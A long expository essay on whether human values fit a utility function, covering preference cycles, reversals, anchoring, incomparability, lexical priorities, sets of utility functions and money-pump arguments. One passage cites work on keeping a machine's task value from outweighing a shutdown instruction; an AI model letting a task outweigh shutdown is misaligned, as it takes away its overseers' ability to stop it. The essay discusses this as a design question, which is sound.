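Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed lotteries so that always choosing the one likelier to pay more would produce a cycle. For example, one lottery might pay 2, 4 or 9 with equal chance, a second 1, 6 or 8, and a third 3, 5 or 7. The first has a five in nine chance of paying more than the second, as does the second against the third and the third against the first. Someone who always picks the lottery likelier to pay more will therefore prefer the first to the second,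 the second to the third, and the third to the first. With lotteries based on this principle, Butler and Pogrebna found that a cycle could be the most common pattern of preference, even after they allowed for shifting but transitive preferences.

A person with no stable ranking of her options can also make few cyclic choices. Rubinstein and Segal (2012) proved that several random ways of choosing among three options produce transitive choices most of the time, so such a person could appear to have a stable ranking and make occasional mistakes.

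Cycles seem to be uncommon with ordinary options and fairly easy to provoke with special ones. Transitivity can be defended by saying that a person's ranking is transitive at any one time but changes from day to day, but that person then has a series of utility functions rather than one. The professor's choices look stable again once a helper knows where she taught, but nobody has found a similar fact for most of the students choosing between wheels. Almost all of these experiments also force people to pick one of two options, which hides any preferential gap.

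### Prices that depend on the question

In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people could rank the same two bets in opposite ways depending on how they were asked. In a typical pair, a safe bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise loses $1, and a long shot offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise loses $1.50. Each wins about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's first experiment, 127 of 173 participants priced the long shot higher every time they chose the safe bet. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the experiments had been careless and ran their own version in 1979 with real money, but the reversals persisted.

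If a person's price for a bet is the sum she finds exactly as good as the bet, a reversal is a cycle. Say she prices the long shot at $6 and the safe bet at $4. Then she finds the long shot as good as $6, prefers $6 to $4, and finds $4 as good as the safe bet, yet she prefers the safe bet to the long shot. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman tested whether reversals are cycles in 1990 by also offering people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum. Only about a tenth of the reversals came from cyclic choices. In about two thirds, people had overpriced the long shot, naming a price higher than a sum they would have chosen over it. Asking for a price seems to draw more attention to the $16 prize than asking for a choice does.

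Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) showed that an irrelevant number can also change how much people will pay. They presented 55 business students with six products, including a cordless keyboard and two bottles of wine. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then named the most they would pay. Real sales depended on the answers. On average, the 20% of students with the highest digits would pay at most $56 for the keyboard, and the 20% with the lowest would pay at most $16.

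Within each group, however, almost everyone offered more for the keyboard than for the trackball, and more for the rarer wine than for the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In another of their experiments, people named the payment they would need to listen to an unpleasant noise. A random starting figure changed how much they asked for, but they consistently asked for more to listen for longer. An economist who saw only one person's answers would find an orderly utility function and could not tell that another starting figure would have produced a different one.

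The size of the anchoring effect is uncertain. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) found only weak anchoring in similar experiments with goods and lotteries, and Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) found a much smaller effect when they replicated the noise experiment. An effect half as large would still make it hard to infer exact trade-offs from stated prices, but it would distort the ranking of a keyboard and a trackball less.

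### How nearly people fit

All these experiments look for failures, and many use questions designed to provoke them. Researchers can also give people a range of neutral problems and measure how close their choices come to fitting a utility function.

Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman (2014) did this with 1,182 members of a Dutch household panel. In each of 25 problems, a participant divided a budget between two accounts, each equally likely to be the one that paid out. The relative price of the accounts changed from problem to problem.

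To see how the score works, suppose a man has 10 to spend on tokens in a red account and a blue account. In the first problem, a red token costs 1 and a blue token costs 2, and he buys 2 red and 4 blue. In the second, the prices are swapped, and he buys 4 red and 2 blue. He spends all 10 each time, but in each problem, the bundle he chose in the other problem would have cost only 8. If more tokens are better, no utility function fits both choices, because each bundle would have to be better than the other.

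The score, called the critical cost efficiency index, is the largest fraction to which we can shrink every budget so that no contradictions of this kind remain. If his budgets were just under 80% of their original size, he could not have afforded the bundle he turned down in either problem, so his score is 0.8. A person whose choices contain no contradictions scores 1. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that a finite set of such choices fits a utility function in which more is better exactly when they contain no contradictions.

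The Dutch participants averaged about 0.88, well above the score of a simulated person who chooses at random. So an average participant behaved like a utility maximiser who wasted about 12% of the budget. Younger and better educated people scored higher, as did people with higher incomes. Among people of similar income and education, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15% to 19% more household wealth. This suggests that low scores partly reflect poor decisions rather than just unusual tastes, although a correlation can't prove it.

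A high score does not rule out poor choices. Someone who puts all her money in the red account whatever it costs scores a perfect 1, because she maximises her red tokens. But the accounts are equally likely to pay, so when red is more expensive she could get a larger prize at the same odds by buying blue. Choi and colleagues computed a stricter score to detect such choices. The experiment could not have detected the Allais pattern, because the odds were always one half. Its results support a rough ranking of bundles, but not the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.

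### A preference or a slip?

Suppose a woman has a 90% chance of winning $25, worth $22.50 on average, and would sell it for $18. From this price alone, a helper can't tell whether she dislikes risk that much or has misjudged what the gamble is worth to her. The helper should respect her price and look for a buyer at $19 in the first case, but tell her to keep the gamble in the second.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tried to separate attitudes to risk from mistakes by removing the risk. He described a gamble as 100 boxes, of which 90 contain $25 and 10 are empty. In the lottery version, a participant receives the contents of one box opened at random. In the version Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, she receives the total contents of the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. Anyone who values the mirror at a different amount is making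 a mistake, because it involves no risk.

In the main experiment, 184 people recruited online valued 12 lotteries and their mirrors. With lotteries, they followed the pattern prospect theory describes. They overvalued small chances of a gain and undervalued large ones, did the reverse with losses, and gave losses more weight than gains. They made almost the same errors with mirrors. The over- and undervaluing was about 97% as strong as with lotteries, and the extra weight on losses about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to show larger deviations with lotteries (a correlation of 0.62). The pattern appeared with mirrors for 82% of participants, and with lotteries alone for only 14%. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is a shortcut people use to value anything complicated.

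Asking people directly for a price, instead of giving them a list of choices, changed their valuations about four times as much as replacing the lotteries with riskless mirrors did.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in a comment with the same title, argue that the experiment confused participants. Three quarters of them got at least one comprehension question wrong. Among the remaining quarter, the typical person priced mirrors correctly and lotteries as prospect theory predicts. Uri Simonsohn adds on the blog Data Colada that 21% of participants valued a plainly worse option above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. He also shows how inattention can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A person who picks at random from a list of prices between $0 and $25 will on average choose one near the middle, which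 is too high for a gamble worth $2.50 and too low for one worth $22.50.

A choice between two options doesn't have this problem, because random answers push the result towards an even split. The evidence from such choices conflicts. Simonsohn cites an experiment by George Wu in which people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently, while Oprea cites one by Ferdinand Vieider in which they treated them nearly alike.

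Oprea (2025) points out in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the critics had switched from averages to medians. Among people with no wrong answers, the average valuation of mirrors still deviates in the direction of prospect theory, and about three quarters of all errors are in that direction. The correlation between mirrors and lotteries also remains. He notes that the questions were there to teach the rules, and that error rates on the mirror questions fell by more than half as people went through them. Both sides are right about the numbers. Most people who understood the task priced mirrors correctly, and the rest mostly erred in the same direction. This shows that prospect-theory patterns can come from mistakes, but it is weak evidence about how much of the pattern in lotteries comes from them.

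The 2026 experiments by Bernheim and colleagues weaken it further. They gave people riskless versions of common ratio choices, in which the participant draws a coloured ticket from a bag but every ticket pays the same sum, which she has to work out. At first they found the same anomalies in riskless and risky choices, as Oprea had. When the instructions stressed that the task involved no risk, or when the analysis left out people who had described the options incorrectly, the anomalies nearly vanished from the riskless choices but stayed strong in the risky ones. The most likely explanation is that many people had mistaken the riskless task for a gamble and applied their ordinary attitude to risk.

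Bernheim and colleagues also tried two other ways of finding mistakes. One was to check whether people understood their options. Those who described the odds and prizes correctly showed more of the common ratio effect than those who did not. But this check misses many mistakes, since about a quarter of the plainly worse choices in the riskless tasks came from people who had described both options correctly. The other was to ask people how confident they were. Participants who were less than 50% confident chose the safer option 43% of the time, against 78% for the rest, so by this method the people *without* the anomaly are making mistakes. When the researchers asked why confidence was low, the most common answer for risky choices was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which does not indicate a poor decision.

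Some people may not have settled preferences. Expected utility theory implies that nobody should prefer a coin toss between two lotteries to each lottery on its own, because the toss's expected utility is the average of theirs, which can't exceed both. Yet people often choose such mixtures. Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether they like mixing for its own sake, choose noisily, or are unsure what they prefer. Fewer than 15% of his observations were consistent with a taste for mixing itself.

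None of these methods can establish on its own whether the Allais choices are a mistake. Some participants revise inconsistent choices when they see the conflict, which is evidence about what they would want on reflection. But the claim that people's choices fit a utility function is doubtful even without that evidence. A single utility function over money and goods approximates people's choices fairly well in simple settings, but it fails in predictable ways when the odds, the wording or the method of asking changes.

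### A value signal in the brain

If we could directly measure how much a person values each option, we could more easily tell when they chose one by accident. Some neuroscientists think the brain contains such a measure.

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad (2006) recorded from single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey was equally likely to choose one drop of juice A or three drops of juice B, they counted a drop of A as worth three drops of B. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of the chosen juice in these units, whichever juice it was and wherever the monkey had to look to get it. They took this as evidence that the brain puts different goods on a common scale before choosing.

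Padoa-Schioppa reported in 2009 that the neurons adjust to the range of amounts on offer, so the same drop of juice changes their firing less when larger amounts are available. This need not count against a utility function, since replacing u with 4u + 1 leaves every choice the same. But we can interpret a firing rate as a value only if we know the scale the neurons were using at the time.

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv (2021) reject the idea that the brain computes values, in the orbitofrontal cortex or anywhere else. They point out that an option's value varies with many other things, such as how much attention the option attracts and what the animal expects to taste, so a neuron that seems to track value may be tracking one of those. They also argue that choosing does not require values. An animal can compare options one feature at a time, as Tversky's participants seem to have done with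 the wheels, or learn directly which action to take in which situation. Its choices might then look as if they maximised a value, even though its brain never computes one.

Experiments that interfere with the neurons are better evidence than recordings, but they have not settled the matter. Ballesta and colleagues (2020) changed monkeys' choices between juices by passing a weak current through the orbitofrontal cortex, as expected if the values there drive choice. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2022) silenced the same region in rats during a task with changing rewards. The rats became worse at learning from the outcomes of their choices, but silencing the region at the moment of choice had little effect. Both results could be true, since the experiments used different species and tasks.

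Even an undisputed value signal in the brain would solve only part of the problem. It might reveal that a participant valued the long shot at $4 and absent-mindedly wrote down $6. But if it showed that the woman valued a 90% chance of $25 at $18, we still couldn't tell whether she disliked the risk or had misjudged how much a 90% chance is worth.

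## Can values be incomparable or ranked in strict priority?

An experimenter who makes someone choose between two options will record a preference whether or not she has one, so a forced choice can't reveal a preferential gap. Since the 1950s, economists and philosophers have looked for such gaps by asking what happens when one of the options is made slightly better.

### A small pay rise

The philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose the law job pays $80,000, and she judges that neither career is better for her than the other. The firm then raises its offer to $85,000. The new offer is clearly better than the old one, but she still doesn't judge it better than the music career.

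Ruth Chang, another philosopher, calls this the small-improvement argument. Write L for law, L+ for law with the pay rise, and C for the clarinet. In the general form that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives, it runs as follows:

1. Neither L nor C is better than the other.
2. L+ is better than L.
3. L+ is not better than C.
4. Therefore L and C are not equally good either.

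The conclusion follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. If L ∼ C and L ≺ L+, then C ≺ L+, which contradicts the third judgement. No utility function fits all three judgements. If u(L) = u(C), then u(L+) must be greater than u(C), which again contradicts the third judgement. If u(L) and u(C) differ, one career is better, which contradicts the first.

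If she were indifferent at $80,000, one extra dollar would be enough to give her a preference, but if she cannot compare the options, neither a modest pay rise nor a modest pay cut would give her one.

### What the judgements might mean

Raz accepts the conclusion. He thinks the careers are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If so, she has no utility function over them. Raz also considers an offer of a large sum of money to leave one's spouse for a month. Many people would find the offer insulting, and he thinks refusing to compare companionship with money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined. The objection matters less when the aim is to describe one person's values, because the conventions she lives by help shape them.

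Chang (2002), in *Possibility of Parity*, proposes that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls this fourth relation being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, with each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor. Chang thinks that a small difference along one dimension can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. This step is the weak point, because many small differences can add up to a large one, as when someone removes grains from a heap one at a time.

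A utility function can't represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. But in Wlodek Rabinowicz's analysis, values can be on a par even though each person has a complete ranking. He holds that one option is better than another if reason requires us to prefer it, and that two options are on a par if reason permits either preference. One graduate may then prefer law and another music. Each has her own utility function, but no single function represents what both have reason to prefer.

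John Broome suspects that the word "better" is merely vague, like "bald". Suppose the lawyer's salary rises gradually from $10,000 to $1 million. Music is clearly better at the bottom and law at the top, but in between it is indeterminate which is better. He also argues that a zone of incommensurability could not have blurred edges. If it did, there would be a salary near its upper edge at which it is false that music is better and indeterminate whether law is. Broome's "collapsing principle" says that if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Law would therefore be better at that salary, which contradicts the indeterminacy. The same argument rules out every blurred case, so the zone would have to end at an exact dollar, which is hard to believe.

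The collapsing principle is controversial because it turns a borderline case into a definite one, and several philosophers have published counterexamples to it. But Broome's suspicion doesn't depend on it. *The small improvement argument* (2008) points out that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from vagueness, since "not better" in the first and third judgements may only mean "not definitely better". If so, we could make her ranking precise in many ways, each with its own utility function, and no fact about her would favour one of them, so choosing one would be arbitrary.

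She may also not know which career is better. In that case she has a utility function, and a summer in a law office might help her discover it. No example can rule this out, because anyone who says that neither career is better may be unable to tell which one is. Some philosophers argue that it follows from the logic of comparative words that one of any two things is at least as good as the other.

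But ignorance doesn't fully explain her indecision. Suppose she thinks that law and music are equally likely to be the better career, and that either would be better by the same margin. An extra $5,000 for choosing law then raises its expected utility and should tip her choice. If it doesn't, she isn't treating her ignorance as a gamble with known odds.

### When one value always comes first

A man who refuses any sum to leave his wife for a month may still be able to compare companionship with money. He may put companionship first and consider money only when two options offer the same companionship. Raz rejects this reading because it implies that people who take the money act against reason, but some people may see their own values this way.

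Let (a, b) be an outcome with amount a of companionship and amount b of money. In a lexical ordering, (a, b) ≺ (a′, b′) if a < a′, or if a = a′ and b < b′. Dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match. This ordering is complete and transitive, but the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function represents it when both amounts can vary continuously.

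To see why, let a and b be any real numbers from 0 to 1, and suppose that a function u represents the ordering.

- For each a, more money is better, so u(a, 0) < u(a, 1). Some fraction lies between these two numbers. Call it q(a).
- If a < a′, then u(a, 1) < u(a′, 0), because companionship comes first. The whole interval for a therefore lies below the interval for a′, and q(a) and q(a′) are different fractions.
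- Every real number from 0 to 1 would then have a fraction of its own. But there are too many real numbers for that: fractions can be arranged in an endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that the real numbers can't. So u does not exist.

The proof fails if the first value is counted in whole numbers. Suppose a man cares first about how many promises he breaks, n, and then about how many dollars he has, m. The function −n + m/(m + 100) ranks his outcomes correctly, because the money term is always less than 1 and so can't make up for a broken promise.

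Even this function goes wrong once chance is involved. It gives 0 to keeping a promise and having nothing, 0.5 to keeping it and having $100, and −1 to breaking it and having nothing. A gamble that pays $100 but carries a probability *p* of breaking the promise and getting nothing has expected utility

0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*

which is above 0 whenever *p* is less than a third. So the function implies that he would risk almost a one-in-three chance of breaking his promise for $100. If he really puts promises first, he accepts no risk at all, and this violates Continuity. With any chance of a broken promise, the gamble is worse than keeping the promise and having nothing, and with no chance it is better, so at no point are the two equally good.

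One remedy is to replace the single number with a vector, a list of numbers compared in order of priority. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, do this for a machine that must shut down when told to. With a single number, a valuable enough task could outweigh the instruction, so they put obeying the instruction first in the vector and the task second.

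Strict priority is hard to live by, however. If one route to work raises the man's chance of breaking a promise by one in a billion, he must take the other route, however expensive it is. Since most choices slightly change his chance of breaking some promise, money would hardly ever affect his decisions.

The philosopher James Griffin describes a milder pattern, in which *enough* of one good outranks any amount of another. A utility function can represent this if the utility of money levels off. For example, any amount of money might add at most 1 unit of utility, while a long marriage adds 2. No fortune would then make up for losing the marriage, but the man could still risk driving to work on an icy road. I suspect most people who call something priceless mean something like this.

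### Several utility functions at once

For gaps, the usual substitute is a set of utility functions. Suppose the would-be lawyer cares about income, i, in tens of thousands of dollars, and about creative satisfaction, c, on a scale from 0 to 10. She has no settled view of how to weigh them. One function counts income double and the other counts satisfaction double:

u₁ = 2i + c

u₂ = i + 2c

| Career | Income | Satisfaction | u₁ | u₂ |
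|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $80,000 | 3 | 19 | 14 |
| Law with the pay rise | $85,000 | 3 | 20 | 14.5 |
| Clarinet | $40,000 | 7 | 15 | 18 |

She finds one option at least as good as another only if both functions rank it at least as high. Both rank law with the pay rise above law without it, so she prefers law with the pay rise. But u₁ ranks both versions of law above the clarinet and u₂ ranks both below it, so there is a preferential gap between the clarinet and each version of law. These two gaps and her preference for the pay rise are the three judgements in the small-improvement argument. The gap covers every law salary between $60,000 and $120,000. She prefers music when law pays $60,000 or less, and law when it pays $120,000 or more. She would be indifferent only if law and music scored equally on both functions, which happens at no salary.

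Robert Aumann developed this approach in 1962. In *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004) proved that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms except Completeness, and the range of prizes meets a technical condition, then a set of utility functions can represent those preferences. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If the set contains only one function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation.

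The rule can rank gambles even when it can't rank their prizes. Caspar Hare describes a case in which two gambles offer the same pair of unranked prizes, but one adds a small bonus whichever way the coin lands. In the career example, the first gamble gives her law on heads and music on tails, each with an extra $5,000. The second gives her music on heads and law on tails, without the bonus. She has no preference between what the two gambles give her on heads, or between what they give her on tails. But the first gamble averages 18 on u₁ and 16.5 on u₂, compared with 17 and 16 for the second, so under the rule she should choose the first, and Hare agrees that she should.

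Other verdicts are harder to accept. Suppose she could also take a teaching job that pays $60,000 and offers 4.5 in satisfaction, which scores 16.5 on u₁ and 15 on u₂. She has a gap between teaching and law, and another between teaching and the clarinet. But a coin toss between law and the clarinet averages 17 on u₁ and 16 on u₂, so she prefers the toss to teaching even though she prefers neither law nor the clarinet to teaching. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that if she prefers one gamble to another, she must prefer some possible prize of the first to some possible prize of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence when there are gaps over a rich enough range of outcomes, and recommends giving up Independence. Representing gaps with a set of utility functions requires giving up Negative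 Dominance instead.

A simpler alternative gives each career an interval from its lowest score to its highest, and ranks one career above another only if its whole interval is higher. Law then runs from 14 to 19, law with the pay rise from 14.5 to 20, and the clarinet from 15 to 18. All three intervals overlap, so this method doesn't rank law with the pay rise above law without it. The set of functions does, because each function uses the same weights for both versions of law and so scores the one with the pay rise higher.

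Gaps in a ranking can also break up a cycle. Moral philosophers have found sets of attractive principles about the size and happiness of populations that together rank outcomes in a circle. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley treats these conflicts as evidence that some of the outcomes are unranked, and proves that at least two of the comparisons in a cycle have to become gaps. Suppose the principles make B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and A at least as good as C. Giving up only the last comparison doesn't leave A and C unranked, because the other two still make C at least as good as A by transitivity.

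### Looking for gaps in the laboratory

*Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2015) reports an experiment that in effect applied the small-improvement argument. Participants chose between two urns of 100 red and black balls, and won €15 if a ball of their colour was drawn. Over 21 questions, the number of winning balls in one urn fell from 100 to 0 in steps of five, while the mix in the other urn was unknown to participants. They could also tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", in which case a random device chose for them.

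A person with complete preferences should tick that box at most once. If the unknown urn is exactly as good to her as 45 winning balls, the urn must be better than 40 and worse than 50. Yet 48% of the 35 participants in the main analysis ticked the box at least twice, so for many of them a tick can't have meant indifference. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because 90% of a new group ticked the box at most once when a sure €7.50 replaced the unknown urn.

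Some people might randomise because they enjoy leaving the choice to chance. Someone with complete preferences who keeps randomising must prefer that to either urn, and so should be willing to pay a little for it, while someone who can't rank the urns may not be. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, used this difference to sort the people whose choices conflicted with standard models of complete preferences. About half of them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third seemed to like randomising, and the rest behaved in ways that fitted both explanations. The people they sorted were about half of all participants, so roughly a quarter of participants showed clear signs of incomplete preferences.

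An unknown urn, however, creates uncertainty about the odds rather than about what a person values. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) tried to separate these two kinds of uncertainty. They asked 639 people to compare gambles that depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. Participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them "exactly the same", or say they didn't know how they ranked them. An algorithm estimated each person's tastes from these answers and then chose a gamble for them. It ignored "don't know" answers, so participants had a reason to answer that way when a guess might distort the estimate.

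In all, 39% said "don't know" at least once, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. Several checks suggest that they did not simply mean indifference:

- When the two gambles were identical, 93% ranked them the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know.
- People tended to say "the same" about gambles with similar payoffs and "don't know" about gambles with very different ones.
- In a separate group, about half said "don't know" when the payoffs were hidden in complicated formulas with unknown terms.

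When Nielsen and Rigotti gave new participants exact odds, 37% still said "don't know" at least once, so uncertainty about the word of the day was not the main cause of these answers. The result suggests that people's tastes are unsettled. For example, they may not know how much risk they are willing to take.

The participants also answered the same questions with only the first two options. When they had stated a preference with all four options, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time with only two, and 95% of them did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti count these reversals as indirect evidence of gaps, which seems too generous, since anyone who chooses a little randomly will reverse at least one choice in 50 questions. Their finding that "don't know" and indifference account for about a third of the intransitive forced choices is more useful, because it suggests that some of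 the cycles in earlier experiments came from forcing people to choose.

Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (*Difficult Decisions*, 2025) object that the algorithm did not guarantee that answering honestly was in participants' interest, and that participants could not indicate a preference for randomising. In their own experiment, 218 students bet on which of two shapes was larger and could choose to randomise between the two bets. For each bet, students also stated what known chance of winning they would consider equally good, as a single number or a range. When students randomised, their answers were consistent with indifference in 32% of cases and with a preference for hedging in another 38%. The remaining 30% fitted no plausible model of complete preferences.

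One comparison in that experiment resembles the choice of career. When students compared two shapes with almost equal areas, they picked the larger one about equally often for squares and rectangles. But they rated the bets as exactly even for 50% of the square pairs and only 18% of the rectangle pairs, and gave a range for 32% of the square pairs and 54% of the rectangle pairs. Squares differ only in side length, while one rectangle can be longer but narrower than another. Having to trade one dimension against another seems to make gaps more common and indifference less common.

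People who fail to choose between options may be indifferent rather than have a gap in their preferences. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick more than one item from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to maximising a utility function, typically one with several ties. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), however, reports data in which gaps and intransitive preferences appear together. A set of utility functions can't represent that combination, because if every function ranks x above y and y above z, every function also ranks x above z.

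Gaps therefore seem to be real but uncommon when people compare small sums of money. We would least expect gaps in these comparisons, so the 3% is weak evidence of how often people can't rank two careers.

### The argument from pluralism

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values are distinct and cannot be ranked by a common measure. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, concludes that if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can represent human values completely. A utility function puts all outcomes in one order, and according to Spizzirri, no such order exists under Berlin's pluralism. Any function would have to invent weights, switch between conflicting orders or leave something out.

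The argument does not justify its step from many values to no ranking. Both u₁ and u₂ contain two separate values, so a woman who was sure of either function would be a pluralist with a complete ranking. She would only need to judge which combinations of income and creativity she prefers, without having to think that they are the same kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise says that pluralism does not by itself entail incommensurability.

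A sense of loss is also not evidence that there is no ranking. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even though she clearly prefers the vanilla. Many of the conflicts that pluralists describe could likewise have a right answer that still involves a loss.

A case in which a person can't rank two particular outcomes, even after a small improvement to one, would support Spizzirri's conclusion. Raz's careers are such a case if we take the judgements at face value. One such case rules out a complete ranking for that person, and so defeats the claim that a single utility function captures everything she values. But it doesn't rule out representing her values with a set of utility functions, and Spizzirri grants that plural values can be represented without a common measure.

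Spizzirri's remaining objection is that a machine has to act, so it must use hidden weights, break ties arbitrarily or ask a person every time. He thinks that an arbitrary choice abandons any claim to follow human values, but this is true only if those values favour one option. If neither career is better, a person who picks one at random does not act against her values, although a series of such picks could leave her worse off if she kept changing careers. An arbitrary pick also differs from a hidden weighting, because someone who tosses a coin between music and law at $80,000 will toss it again when the salary rises to $85,000, while someone with fixed weights needs a coin at only one salary.

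## Would a fully rational person's values fit a utility function?

According to the reflection claim, people's values would fit a utility function after ideal reflection. Someone can hold this claim and still accept the experimental findings on cycles, gaps and Allais choices, because she can regard inconsistent preferences as being like errors in arithmetic, which a person corrects once she notices them. But the claim needs an argument that reason requires people to satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. Without that requirement, a person could reflect for as long as she liked and reasonably keep preferences that violate the axioms.

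The usual argument is that anyone who violates the axioms can end up throwing away something she values.

### The dean's three contracts

In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson imagines an academic in 1955 choosing among three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers A to B and B to C, because an extra $500 doesn't make up for a drop of one rank. But she prefers C to A, because she thinks an extra $1,000 is enough to make up for a drop of two ranks.

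She starts with A. The dean offers to replace it with C for $20, and she pays. She then pays another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. She now has her original contract and $60 less, and the dean can begin again. Philosophers call this a money pump.

She can escape this version by thinking ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can predict that she would accept the third, so accepting the second would leave her back at A and $60 poorer. She is better off stopping at C, which she prefers to A even after paying $20.

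Gustafsson therefore describes another pump that works on people who plan. The dean lets her pay $20 now to keep A and end the meeting. If she refuses, he will offer her B for nothing, and if she refuses that, he will offer her C for nothing. Working backwards, she sees that she would take C over A at the last offer. Her choice at the second offer would therefore be between B and C, and she would take B. Paying $20 now gets her A instead of B, which she thinks is worth the money. So she pays, although she could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. She foresaw everything and followed her preferences at each step, so the fault seems to lie in the preferences.

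Few people will ever meet such a dean, and those who do can walk out. Gustafsson replies that the pump is a test for a fault in her preferences, which she has whether or not anyone exploits it.

She might also say that having A after a morning's bargaining is a different outcome from having A at the start, just as the trader who paid three fares might say she had been on holiday. Gustafsson allows two outcomes to count as different only if a rational person may care about the difference. His argument therefore depends on a judgement that isn't in the axioms, about which differences are worth caring about.

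### A pump for preferential gaps

The would-be lawyer in the previous section couldn't rank the clarinet against law at $80,000, or against law at $85,000. Suppose she has the $80,000 job and only ever swaps for something she prefers. A recruiter offers her the clarinet post and says that if she takes it, she can then swap it for law at $85,000. She doesn't prefer the clarinet post to her current job, so she refuses it and stays on $80,000, when two swaps would have earned her $5,000 more. This is called a single-sweetening pump because one of the original options is offered again in a slightly improved form.

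In a souring version of the pump, she starts with law at $85,000, swaps it for the clarinet, and then swaps the clarinet for law at $80,000. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her $5,000.

In both cases she follows a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy would have been better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. AI safety researchers who use coherence arguments, like the one Shah disputed, often cite theorems in support. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley went through these theorems and found that none of them proves that people who depart from expected utility theory are liable to follow dominated strategies:

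- The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage establish which preferences fit a utility function. They have nothing to do with dominated strategies.
- Dutch book arguments show that a bookmaker can guarantee a profit from someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability. They constrain her beliefs and leave her preferences alone.
- The complete class theorem does connect avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes from the start that preferences are complete and transitive.

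Money pumps are arguments rather than theorems, and they need assumptions about how people choose. Thornley points out that neither career pump forces the woman to lose anything. She can avoid both by never settling for an option if she has turned down, or could still get, something she prefers to it. In either pump, she could end up with law at $80,000, law at $85,000 or the clarinet. The rule excludes law at $80,000 because she prefers law at $85,000, and it leaves her free to choose either of the others.

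The rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she can predict her own choices. It only restricts what she does when she has no preference.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Sami Petersen turned this idea into a formal rule and proved that it works in decision problems of any finite size. At each point, the person considers the plans that are acceptable to her now, drops any that was worse than another of these plans at an earlier choice, and picks freely from the rest. She then never ends up with something worse than she could have had. The result also holds when some events depend on chance, provided she judges each plan by its prospects at the time. Her preferences need not be fully transitive, as long as no chain of "at least as good as" judgements returns to its starting point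 with a strict preference somewhere along the way.

### Would she fill the gaps anyway?

John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that people and machines with gaps will tend to fill them. They treat incomplete preferences as the preferences of a committee whose members each have a veto. In their example, John and David share a pizza, and swap it for another only if both agree. Both like cheese least and sausage most, but they disagree about the rest:

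| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Better | pepperoni | anchovy |
| Middle | mushroom | pepperoni |
| Worse | anchovy | mushroom |

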